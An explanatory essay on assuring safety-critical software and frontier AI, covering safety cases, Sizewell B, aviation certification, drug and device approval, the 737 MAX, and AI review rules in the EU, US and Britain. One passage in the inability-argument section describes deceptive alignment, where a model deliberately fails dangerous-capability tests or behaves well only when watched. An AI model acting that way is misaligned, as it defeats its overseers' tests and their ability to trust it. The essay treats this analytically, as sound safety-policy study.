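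Jones and colleagues found that they could forecast several kinds of bad behaviour, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis, over up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. This makes the method useful as an early warning, but less suitable for proving that a model meets a strict limit, because small errors grow as the forecast extends further. In the example above, if the riskiest of the 10,000 requests had a 1 in 30,000 chance of causing harm instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for a million requests would be about 1 in 310 instead of 1 in 60.

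The forecast also assumes that future requests will resemble those in the test. Attackers who search for the worst requests will find them sooner than the forecast predicts. The developer must also choose in advance which behaviour to measure, so a forecast for chemical synthesis gives no warning of a harm that nobody thought to measure.

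## Safety cases: arguing from design as well as from tests

When a maker cannot run enough tests to show that a product is safe, it can combine the tests with other evidence, such as an analysis of the design. A safety case presents this evidence in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. British nuclear inspectors relied on one in the 1990s to approve reactor software that nobody could test exhaustively. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that leading AI developers now refer to safety cases in their policies.

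### The parts of a safety case

The author of a safety case makes a claim, gives evidence for it, explains how the evidence supports the claim, and states the assumptions behind that reasoning. Suppose that a hospital wants to use a program that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, with a radiologist checking every scan. A very short case might read:

- Claim: for adults scanned on two named machines, the program and the radiologist together miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 collapsed lungs.
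- Argument: the program misses fewer than 1 in 100, and the radiologist finds at least nine-tenths of those. Multiplying 1/100 by 1/10 gives 1/1,000.
- Evidence: the program found the collapsed lung in all 300 test scans that showed one. In a separate study, radiologists working alone found more than nine-tenths of collapsed lungs. Engineers have also inspected the few lines of ordinary code that reject scans from other machines.
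- Assumptions: the hospital's patients resemble those in the tests, and a radiologist is as likely to spot a collapsed lung that the program missed as any other.

The last assumption is the weakest step. A collapsed lung that the program misses may also be hard for a person to see, and a radiologist used to the program being right may look less carefully. If radiologists found only half of the collapsed lungs that the program missed, the two together could miss 1 in 200, five times the claimed limit. More tests of the program alone would not reveal this, so the hospital would need a trial in which radiologists read scans that the program had got wrong.

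Unstated assumptions are more dangerous than stated ones because a reviewer cannot challenge them. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), a report by a study group for Britain's nuclear safety advisers, gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket. Its engineers reused software from Ariane 4, and the software failed under launch conditions its designers had not planned for.

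### How Sizewell B's software won approval

The Sizewell B nuclear power station has a computerised primary protection system that shuts down the reactor when something goes wrong. In 1991 the government told Parliament that the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, the forerunner of ONR, would not let the software operate without an acceptable safety case. According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the inspectorate wanted evidence of excellent production, an independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing.

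The operator, Nuclear Electric, made the modest claim that the software would fail to shut down the reactor no more than once in every 1,000 times it had to. The inspectorate would not consider a claim stronger than about 1 in 10,000 for any such software. The system ran four copies of the program, but this protected only against hardware faults, because all four would contain the same programming errors.

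Nuclear Electric therefore added a simpler backup without computers. The backup covered the more likely reactor faults, as a minister had explained in Hansard (1989), and had a target of no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. If the two systems failed independently, they would fail together once in 10 million demands. A second computer program would have been a less convincing backup. Littlewood and colleagues suggest assuming that adding a second, differently written program makes a system little more than ten times as reliable, so two programs that each failed once in 1,000 demands would fail together about once in 10,000.

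Nuclear Electric also spent about as much effort assessing the software as the developer had spent on its own evaluation. Its assessors used different techniques from the developer's, so they produced new evidence. One of their tools was MALPAS, which analyses a program mathematically without running it. Nuclear Engineering International's *Atkins to verify the safety of reactor protection software* (2020) reports that the engineering company Atkins would use the same tool on the protection software for the Hinkley Point C power station.

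In January 1993 a British Computer Society task force called it "unsatisfactory" to depend on every item in a program of 100,000 lines, and suggested upgrading the backup. *Doubts raised over safety at Sizewell* (Wilkie, 1993) quotes a Nuclear Electric manager's reply that the overall safety case did not depend on the software working perfectly. The reply is partly persuasive, because an assessor can raise the software's assumed failure rate and calculate how much more dangerous the whole plant becomes. It is less helpful for the rarer reactor faults, which the backup did not cover.

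A second dispute was about the tests. Assessors ran the software through simulated emergencies, but not in the proportions in which real faults would cause them. Littlewood and colleagues report that the assessors, including the regulator, accepted the 1 in 1,000 claim anyway, while others wanted representative tests to increase confidence in that figure. The group found no objective way to decide whether the extra confidence was necessary.

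Representative testing would have been practical. Showing with 99 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,600 tests without a failure. At about five minutes per test, that would have meant 16 days of continuous running.

EDF and Areva, the designers of a later reactor for Britain, planned to do this. ONR's *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures* records that they proposed 5,000 statistical tests on the real equipment, and possibly 50,000 on a simulator. Those numbers are just enough to support claims that the probability of failure is 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, respectively.

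### Judging aviation software by how people develop it

Flight-control software cannot simply shut down when something goes wrong, because an aircraft is safe only when it is stationary on the ground. Tests cannot show that the software meets the limit of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per flight hour. Aviation regulators therefore require more rigorous development the more harm a failure could do, rather than assigning the software a failure probability.

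In the 1990s the main standard, DO-178B, graded software from A to D. Level A was for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft, and it required the most testing, review and independent checking. The standard had more than 60 objectives, and about 60 per cent of it dealt with the development process, including planning and control of changes.

Traceability was one of its main strengths. Suppose software must warn pilots when the aircraft is close to stalling. The developer links that requirement to a part of the design, then to particular lines of code, and to the tests that exercise them. An inspector can follow the links in either direction, and will be suspicious of any code that serves no requirement.

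Littlewood and colleagues found no independent evidence that meeting these objectives was necessary or sufficient for safety. They also doubted that anyone could predict how relaxing the objectives would affect reliability. The best reply is the industry's record, since software in hundreds of aircraft had run for years without failing. But this record covers only conventional code already in service. Traceability also shows only that software meets its requirements, not that the requirements are right. Flawed requirements contributed to the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX.

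### Learning assurance

Traceability fails for a learned component. Suppose a neural network is required to find the runway in pictures from a camera on the aircraft's nose, including in rain at dusk. No line of code deals with rain or dusk. The 1998 study group recommended against using neural networks in systems that had to be highly reliable.

EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation regulator, acknowledges that developers may be unable to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by breaking down its requirements. Its replacement is "learning assurance", which Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft* traces to a joint study with a Swiss start-up. The developer links each requirement to the training data and the learning process instead of to code. For the runway finder, this would work roughly as follows:

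1. The developer defines the operating conditions, such as daylight and dusk, rain but not snow, and certain types of runway.
2. It shows that the data covers those conditions in suitable proportions, with correct labels.
3. It trains the network and tests it on pictures that it did not use in training. It also checks whether small disturbances, such as dirt on the lens, change the answer.
4. It keeps strict control over which version is in use, and monitors whether performance declines in service.

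The second step can reveal gaps that an average score would hide. Suppose the developer has 100,000 test pictures, but only 40 show a wet runway at dusk. Even if the network finds the runway in all 40, the 3/n rule shows only that it fails less than 7.5 per cent of the time in those conditions.

Learning assurance still produces mostly statistical evidence about behaviour, so it cannot support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. EASA therefore restricts what the systems may do. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems" and barring safety-related systems from continuing to learn in use. Sizewell B's assessors similarly accepted software they could not fully verify but relied on it only modestly.

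The European rules are still proposals. EASA published the first in November 2025, covering AI that assists people or works alongside them, and comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation. In June EASA also released draft guidance on further techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The draft also covers systems that operate with little or no human intervention.

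### Arguing that a frontier model lacks a dangerous ability

For a frontier model, the simplest safety case is an "inability argument", which claims that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, shows how to build one for hacking. Applied to an attack on a hospital, it would have four steps:

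1. The developer describes a way in which the model could cause harm, such as helping an inexperienced criminal break into the hospital's network.
2. It designs a "proxy task" that needs the same skills, such as breaking into a simulated network.
3. It decides which tools, instructions and computing power the model gets in the test.
4. It runs the test. If the model fails, the developer argues that it could not help with the real attack either.

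The proxy task should be somewhat easier than the real attack, so that a model's failure at it is convincing evidence. The third step is usually the weakest, since a model may fail only because it lacks a better tool or more computing power. The developer also needs a convincing list of attacks, because the conclusion covers only the attacks considered. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a broader inability argument covering several dangerous capabilities, but does not claim that such a case would be sound, even for near-term systems.

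An inability argument also no longer holds once a model has the ability. If OpenAI had based a safety case on GPT-5.6 Sol's failure to break into AISI's hardest simulated network, the case would not have worked for GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded in every completed run only months later. British nuclear operators have to keep a safety case up to date as "a living dossier", but here the developer would need a different argument rather than an update.

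The new argument would have to show that safeguards will prevent the harm the model is able to do. This is harder, because the safeguards must work against people trying to defeat them. The developer might have to show that skilled users cannot get past its filters, that nobody can steal the model and remove the filters, and that the model will not act dangerously on its own. If each of these claims had an independent 95 per cent chance of being true, there would still be a 14 per cent chance that at least one was false.

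Both arguments may fail if a model can mislead its testers. In "deceptive alignment", a model appears to share its developer's aims during training and testing while pursuing others. Such a model might deliberately fail a test of dangerous abilities, or follow the rules only when it expects to be watched.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by researchers at a British doctoral centre for safe AI, tries to improve on earlier safety cases for alignment by using methods from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. Its case study combines deceptive alignment with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. The case study draws on theoretical sketches, so it illustrates how to set out such an argument but does not establish that any particular model is safe.

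### Mathematical guarantees

Some researchers want to replace much of this judgement with proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The result is a quantitative guarantee, which may be a proof or a limit on the probability of harm.

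Suppose a warehouse robot travels at 2 metres per second, takes half a second to react, and then slows by 2 metres per second every second. It needs 1.5 seconds and 2 metres to stop. If nobody in the warehouse moves faster than 2 metres per second, a person can cover at most 3 metres in that time. A robot that brakes before anyone comes within 5 metres will therefore never hit a person while it is moving. The proof holds however the robot chooses its route, so a developer could let a neural network steer and have a small, verified program control the brakes.

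Proofs about conventional software are already practical. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) cites seL4, an operating system core that researchers have mathematically checked against a formal specification. But the correctness of such software depends on a known model of the machine that runs it, whereas an AI system often acts in surroundings that its designer only partly understands. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) likewise lists a model of the environment as one of the three things a verifier needs, along with a model of the system and the property to prove.

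The main objection is that nobody can prove that the world model is right. Someone running towards the robot at 4 metres per second covers 6 metres before it stops, and the robot may hit them. Oil on the floor could cause the same accident by lengthening the robot's stopping distance. In both cases the proof would contain no mistake but the description of the warehouse would be wrong, so finding proofs faster would not help.

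Defenders reply that a world model doesn't have to be complete, and that its designers can be cautious. The designers could, for example, assume that people move at 12 metres per second, about the top speed of the fastest sprinters. But the robot would then have to brake whenever anyone came within 20 metres, which would make it almost useless in a busy warehouse.

Another reply is to learn the world model from experience and measure its errors. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that this is feasible, and that a system could detect and correct departures from its specification as it learns. But the measurements are themselves test results, and may not hold in situations the system has never encountered. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) adds that accurate predictions do not ensure safety, because the system can also make errors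 in its observations, planning or actions.

A guarantee is still valuable when the assumptions are few and physical, since a robot's brakes are much easier to check than every decision of a neural network. It is much less promising for a general-purpose chatbot, because the world model would have to predict what millions of people do with the chatbot's answers, and the specification would have to define harm mathematically.

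### The Nimrod and the case for independent challenge

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). The aircraft's safety case, completed in March 2005, should have identified the danger.

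Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that the safety case was full of errors and "missed the key dangers", although it had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Those involved were documenting a conclusion they had already reached. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes his explanation that they had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

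*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) reports the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's argument that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because the people who write them look for evidence that supports a conclusion chosen in advance. An engineer asked to show that an aircraft is safe has less reason to search for a leaking pipe than one asked to find out how the aircraft could catch fire.

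People who write a safety case to win approval have a reason to overlook evidence against it. Critics call this confirmation bias. One defender of safety cases, writing on an engineers' mailing list in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, objects that the term originally meant only acting on a belief and then holding it more strongly because experience seems to fit. That may be right about the term, but it does not answer the criticism.

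A better reply is that independent assessors should try to prove the case wrong, with enough time and access to gather their own evidence. Formal independence is not enough, since the Nimrod had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. Littlewood and colleagues noted in 1998 that the defence industry might limit independent assessment to a few per cent of the development budget, a small fraction of the effort at Sizewell B.

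For a frontier model, an equally serious challenge would let outsiders use their own tools and enough computing power to try to bring out the abilities that the developer says the model lacks. They would also need to be able to attack the safeguards, and to publish or report their findings without the developer's permission.

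## Review before release: who decides, and on what evidence

An assessor who finds a fatal flaw in a safety case can do little unless somebody has the power to stop the release. In medicine and aviation, a regulator has that power. For most AI systems, the maker decides whether to release, and government testers may at best see the system a few weeks beforehand.

### Four forms of review

Review before release takes four main forms, which differ mostly in what happens when the evidence is inconclusive.

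| Form of review | Who must prove what | What the maker submits | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's approval | The maker must show that the product is safe enough | Test data and design documents | The regulator |
| Certification by an outside body | The maker must show that the product meets a standard | Technical documents, and access for inspectors | The certifier |
| Self-assessment | The maker must satisfy itself, and an authority must find fault later | Often only a signed declaration | Only the maker |
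| Voluntary access for government testers | Nobody has to prove anything | The system itself | Only the maker |

When a regulator must approve a product, inconclusive evidence keeps it off the market. Certification works the same way in principle, but the certifier is usually a private company that the maker chooses and pays. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that the company Poly Implant Prothèse was filling breast implants with industrial silicone. About 300,000 women had received the implants. A German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, had approved the company's quality system and visited the factory repeatedly, but the factory's staff knew when the visits were coming and hid the evidence.

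Under self-assessment, an authority can demand the maker's file and order the product off the market, but it first has to notice a problem. Self-assessment therefore suits products whose faults appear quickly and do limited damage.

Voluntary access can produce better evidence than documents because testers can test the system directly. AISI learned far more about OpenAI's models by letting them act on a simulated network than it could have by reading about them. But a company may refuse to provide a model, or release it regardless of what the testers find.

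### The two errors

A reviewer can approve a harmful product or refuse a good one. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without more evidence that it was safe. In countries that allowed the drug, women who took it during pregnancy gave birth to more than 10,000 children with severe defects.

Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide was clearly right, but we know this only because other countries approved it. A refusal normally produces no such evidence, so regulators learn from their wrong approvals but hardly at all from their wrong refusals. If a regulator approves a drug that kills 100 people, there will be autopsies, lawsuits and hearings. If it refuses a heart drug that would have saved 1,000, those people die of heart disease, and few of their families will ever know that the drug existed.

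Critics of the FDA expect it to be too cautious because officials are blamed for approving a harmful drug but not for delaying a useful one. The bias is not inevitable. In the 1980s, people with AIDS knew which experimental drugs they were waiting for, and in 1988 they surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster approval. The agency later created a quicker route for drugs that treat serious diseases.

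With AI, unlike with drugs, the harm from blocking a release may be easier to see than the harm from allowing one. A developer knows which model it cannot sell, and its customers can read the test scores. A job applicant rejected by a biased program may never learn that a program was involved. Catastrophic misuse would be obvious, but only after the damage was done. An AI regulator could therefore face more pressure to approve than a drug regulator does.

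### When one set of results supports both answers

Suppose that a program for reading chest X-rays is allowed at most one dangerous error per 1,000 scans, and that it makes one in a test of 2,000 scans. The best estimate of its error rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit. But the 95 per cent upper bound is about 1 in 425 (4.7/n for one error in n scans), more than twice the limit. A reviewer would therefore approve the program if going by the best estimate but refuse it if going by the upper bound.

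The burden of proof has the same effect. The table shows how many errors would still allow the program to go on sale, if "prove" means to show with 95 per cent confidence.

| Scans tested | Maker must prove the rate is below the limit | Reviewer uses the best estimate | Regulator must prove the rate is above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Not even with 0 | Up to 2 | Up to 5 |
| 3,000 | 0 | Up to 3 | Up to 6 |
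| 12,000 | Up to 6 | Up to 12 | Up to 18 |

A maker who has to prove that a program is safe cannot do so with 2,000 scans, even if the program makes no errors. But if the regulator has to prove that it is dangerous, the regulator could not block it after five errors in 2,000 scans, two and a half times as many as the limit allows. More testing narrows the range of results for which the decision depends on who has the burden of proof, but that range is still wide with 12,000 scans.

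The upper bound is the better guide when the harm would be severe and permanent. It can be too strict when refusing approval leaves something worse in place. If the hospital's doctors make a dangerous error once in 300 scans, the program is probably an improvement even if its error rate is at the upper bound of 1 in 425.

### What drug approval can and cannot catch

In the United States, a 1906 law let the federal government inspect medicines already on the market and remove them, but not refuse them before sale (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024, *An FDA for AI?*). In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the following year Congress required makers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. After the thalidomide disaster, a 1962 law also required evidence that the drug worked.

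A company now tests a drug on animals, then on a small group of people to look for toxic effects, and then on larger groups of patients. The company must register the drug with the FDA before giving it to anyone, so the FDA follows the trials from the start. It then decides whether to approve the drug based on a huge file of results.

Carpenter and Ezell use the term "approval regulation" for a system in which a regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether a company may go ahead. The regulator can insist on good tests because it can refuse the product, and its refusals are credible because they rest on data. A drug company also has a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, since most of its future profits depend on drugs that still need approval. That incentive could be even stronger for AI developers, who release new models every few months.

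Even this system misses many harms. By the 3/n rule, a trial in which 3,000 patients take a drug without a particular side effect shows only that the effect occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. If ten million people then take the drug, up to 10,000 could suffer it. Common harms can also go unnoticed. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a trial showed that long-term use roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Doctors had seen many heart attacks caused by the drug, but could not easily tell them from those that would have happened anyway.

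The FDA can order further studies after approval, but companies are slow to finish them. For drugs that the agency approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments five years later, according to research that Carpenter and Ezell cite. An approval that relies on later evidence provides less assurance than it appears to if nobody enforces the deadline for that evidence.

The agency also accepts stand-ins for the outcomes that matter, such as tumour shrinkage instead of longer survival. Tests of frontier models use stand-ins too, such as a break-in on a simulated network. Drug researchers can eventually check whether shrinking tumours made patients live longer. Nobody wants to check stand-ins for biological attacks this way, because the data would have to come from real attacks.

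### Medical devices: approval by resemblance

Most medical devices that need FDA review reach the American market by a shorter route called 510(k), after a section of the law. The maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, and often needs no clinical trial to do so. Almost all AI devices have taken this route.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 study in JAMA Health Forum, examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had allowed on to the market. Makers had issued 182 recalls, covering 60 of the devices. The most common cause was a wrong diagnosis or measurement, and about 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of the FDA's decision. Devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation were more likely to be recalled.

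The early timing suggests that better tests before release could have caught some of the faults, but the study cannot show how many. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of danger. A recall may require only a software update, and a careful company that monitors its products may recall them more often than a careless one. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90 per cent of the recalls, perhaps partly because more hospitals use their products.

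Resemblance to an older device is a sensible test when that device has a good record and the new one fails in the same ways. An AI program that measures the heart may do the same job as an older program but go wrong on different patients. Each new device can also become the comparison for the next, so small permitted losses can add up. The same can happen when AI developers judge each new model against its rivals. The method has also failed with simpler products. The FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL metal hip in 2008 because it resembled earlier implants, and the company recalled it two years later because so many patients needed it replaced.

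### The 737 MAX: a regulator that relied on the maker

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves every new type of airliner, but it delegates much of the checking to employees of the manufacturer. On the Boeing 737 MAX, those employees assessed much of MCAS, a program that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

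Boeing's crucial decision was to rate an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" instead of "catastrophic". It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The permitted probability of a major failure is about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour, compared with 1 in a billion for a catastrophic one, so the assumption relaxed the requirement by a factor of 10,000. Boeing later increased the tail movement that MCAS could command from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and some of the FAA officials reviewing the aircraft did not know about the change. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA group responsible for pilot training.

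The FAA's own analysis did not prevent the second 737 MAX crash. After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing changed nothing. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

There is a serious case for delegation. The FAA told Congress in 2019 that doing all the certification work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion, and American airlines had an excellent safety record under the system. Congress kept delegation in 2020 but tightened it by letting the FAA approve the individual employees who act on its behalf. The MAX is strong evidence against letting a maker decide how dangerous a failure would be, because every later requirement depends on that judgement. Frontier AI developers make the same judgement when they choose their own capability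 thresholds.

### Would drug-style approval suit frontier models?

Several people have proposed an "FDA for AI", including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who recommended one to Congress in 2023. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the FDA model would transfer easily. Drug approval depends on conditions that took decades to develop, and frontier AI lacks many of them.

A drug is a fixed molecule, so researchers can combine the experiences of thousands of patients. A frontier model changes whenever its developer retrains it, and a customer can alter its abilities by training it further or connecting it to new tools. A regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product. Treating every change as a new product would make reviews endless, but a developer could change almost anything without review if only a new name counted. The regulator could ease the problem by approving some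 kinds of change in advance.

Review at release also comes too late for some dangers. A failed drug harms nobody if it stays on the shelf, but a thief can steal an unreleased model, or its developer can use it internally. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a regulator should have to approve large training runs or the data centres that carry them out. This would catch the danger earlier, but the regulator would be judging a system that did not yet exist and so could not be tested.

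They consider measurement perhaps the most important difficulty. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage, have standard ways to detect it, and see it often enough to calculate its probability. There are no established signs of an approaching AI catastrophe, and testers mostly examine the scenarios they have thought of. Financial regulators did the same before 2008, when their "stress tests" of mortgage lenders did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

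A supporter of approval can answer that a reviewer does not always need a probability of harm, because an argument that the model lacks dangerous abilities may be enough. This answer works only until models begin to pass tests of those abilities.

The other major obstacle is enforcement. Hospitals, insurers and universities notice when a company tests or sells an unapproved drug, but a developer could train a model without telling anyone. Carpenter and Ezell suggest a partial solution in which data-centre operators detect the training of frontier models by the large amount of computing power it uses. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, likewise argue that outsiders can verify and audit limits on the development of frontier models. Detection will get harder if developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power, and it would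 not cover models from countries that do not take part.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval for AI. They note that drug regulation began without a veto and grew stricter as the science improved, and that regulators could learn how to do more from lighter rules for AI, such as registration and incident reports. Competition between countries does not always weaken standards. European drug regulators were once more lenient than the FDA but moved towards the American approach.

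The weakness of this gradual approach, as its proponents acknowledge, is that the worst harm might come before we learn how to prevent it. The United States took 56 years from its first federal drug statute to require that drugs work. By contrast, OpenAI's models took only months to go from never completing AISI's hardest test to completing it every time.

### Europe and California: documents without permission

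The EU's AI Act requires a "conformity assessment" before a high-risk system goes on sale. For most of the uses the Act lists, including hiring, the provider does this assessment itself. It checks its documents, data and risk management under Article 9, signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. Some biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, need an outside certifier if the provider has not fully applied official technical standards. AI inside a product that already needs outside certification generally goes through that product's existing procedure.

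After the postponement, these duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission had argued for a delay partly because the technical standards were not ready. This matters because a company that assesses itself without a standard has to decide on its own what the Act means. But the delay also lets employers keep buying hiring software that nobody has had to assess under the Act.

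Under the EU code of practice for general-purpose models, a developer can release a model without waiting for the AI Office to respond to its report. The Commission can restrict or withdraw the model later. Restriction or withdrawal works for a chatbot on the company's own servers, but not for a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. It covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. The state can fine a company for a false statement or a broken promise, but cannot block a model's release. In 2024 the governor vetoed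 a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and forbidden the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Disclosure still helps, because a court or a rival can check a published claim. But a company could honestly disclose in a published report that it had tested a model very little, and release the model the same day.

### Washington's unwritten licence

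In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the US government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argued that the order set out the basic structure of a workable system but failed to make it mandatory.

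Within days, on 12 June, the Commerce Department nevertheless made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. It used export controls, which restrict foreign access to a technology. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

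The framework remains secret, so, as Conner notes, it is unclear which models it covers, who may see it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. Drug companies know what evidence the FDA expects and can challenge a refusal, but an AI developer facing an unpublished standard cannot tell what evidence would be enough, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat competitors alike. Before the withdrawal, Heath (2026) warned in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the order relied on broad executive discretion and sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Afterward, Hendrix (2026) cited the episode in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* as evidence that companies and officials needed a more stable system.

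Speed is the best argument for what the government did. Export controls took effect immediately, whereas a new approval law could take years, and the withdrawal lasted only 19 days. But this is a better argument for having an emergency power than for using it in place of ordinary review. If officials had good evidence of danger, a published standard would have let other developers look for the same fault in their own models.

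### Who could carry out the reviews

Reviewing frontier models takes people who understand them, and most of those people work for the developers. US government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, according to Carpenter and Ezell. AISI, by comparison, has more than 100 technical specialists, the UK's AI minister told Parliament (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, has compared AISI's £80 million a year with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026).

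Private auditors could supply some of the missing expertise. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that outside experts check developers' safety claims with deep access to confidential information, including the inner workings of models, company records and interviews with staff. They want auditors to examine the whole company, since a model can do harm before anyone outside can use it. They define four levels of assurance:

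- Level 1 matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mostly examines particular systems.
- Level 2 adds more confidential information, relies less on the company's word and covers risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

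The difference between levels 2 and 4 matters for a regulator that would rely on such audits. Boeing's pilots misled officials who had legal authority over the company, and a level 2 auditor could not be sure of detecting similar conduct by an AI developer.

Access is improving at some companies. Lin (2026) reports in *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China* that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, roughly the same access as its in-house staff who assess risk. METR does not need the company's permission to publish what it finds, but Anthropic can require it to withhold some kinds of information, such as customer data and details of the model's design. These terms are good, but Anthropic offered them voluntarily.

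An auditor who depends on the developer for income has a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment shows that the terms of an auditor's employment can change the findings, although a pollution reading is much easier to recheck than a judgement about a frontier model.

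Brundage and colleagues recommend similar protections, including other ways of paying auditors, public disclosure of financial ties, and rules to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. Because a model can change within days, they want each finding to expire when its assumptions no longer hold.

### Britain and the foreign developer

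In Britain, a developer may release a frontier model without showing it to anyone. Leading companies agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023 to let governments test their models before release. By May 2024, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was asking the government to name any company that had refused.

In November 2026 another Commons committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, called for legal powers. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British law. The government has not defined which risks are acceptable, and developers need not produce evidence of safety before release or have their safety claims independently verified. AISI has no legal right to see a model, and the authorities lack the power to halt a dangerous one. The committee wants the government, answerable to Parliament, to decide which risks society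 should accept. It would also be hard to decide who would enforce such a law, because no single body co-ordinates AI regulation in Britain, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found.

Ministers have not been entirely consistent. Narayan (2026) told the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, in a September letter that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". But on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release. His main reason, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026), was that developers might stop offering their newest models in Britain. Officials also fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created.

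Reynolds worried about the second kind of error, losing a good product, and that worry is reasonable for a small market. Britain accounts for roughly 3 per cent of the world economy, and a developer might well skip it to avoid a long review. British companies and hospitals would then lack tools available to their foreign competitors, including tools for finding security flaws before attackers do.

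The argument is weaker against a short and predictable test. American drug companies submit their products to British regulators because they want to sell in Britain, and Byrne similarly says that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold there. The EU already imposes duties on the same American developers. The officials' fear about AISI also partly supports the committee's case, because the government cannot count on access in an emergency if passing an unwelcome law would end that access.

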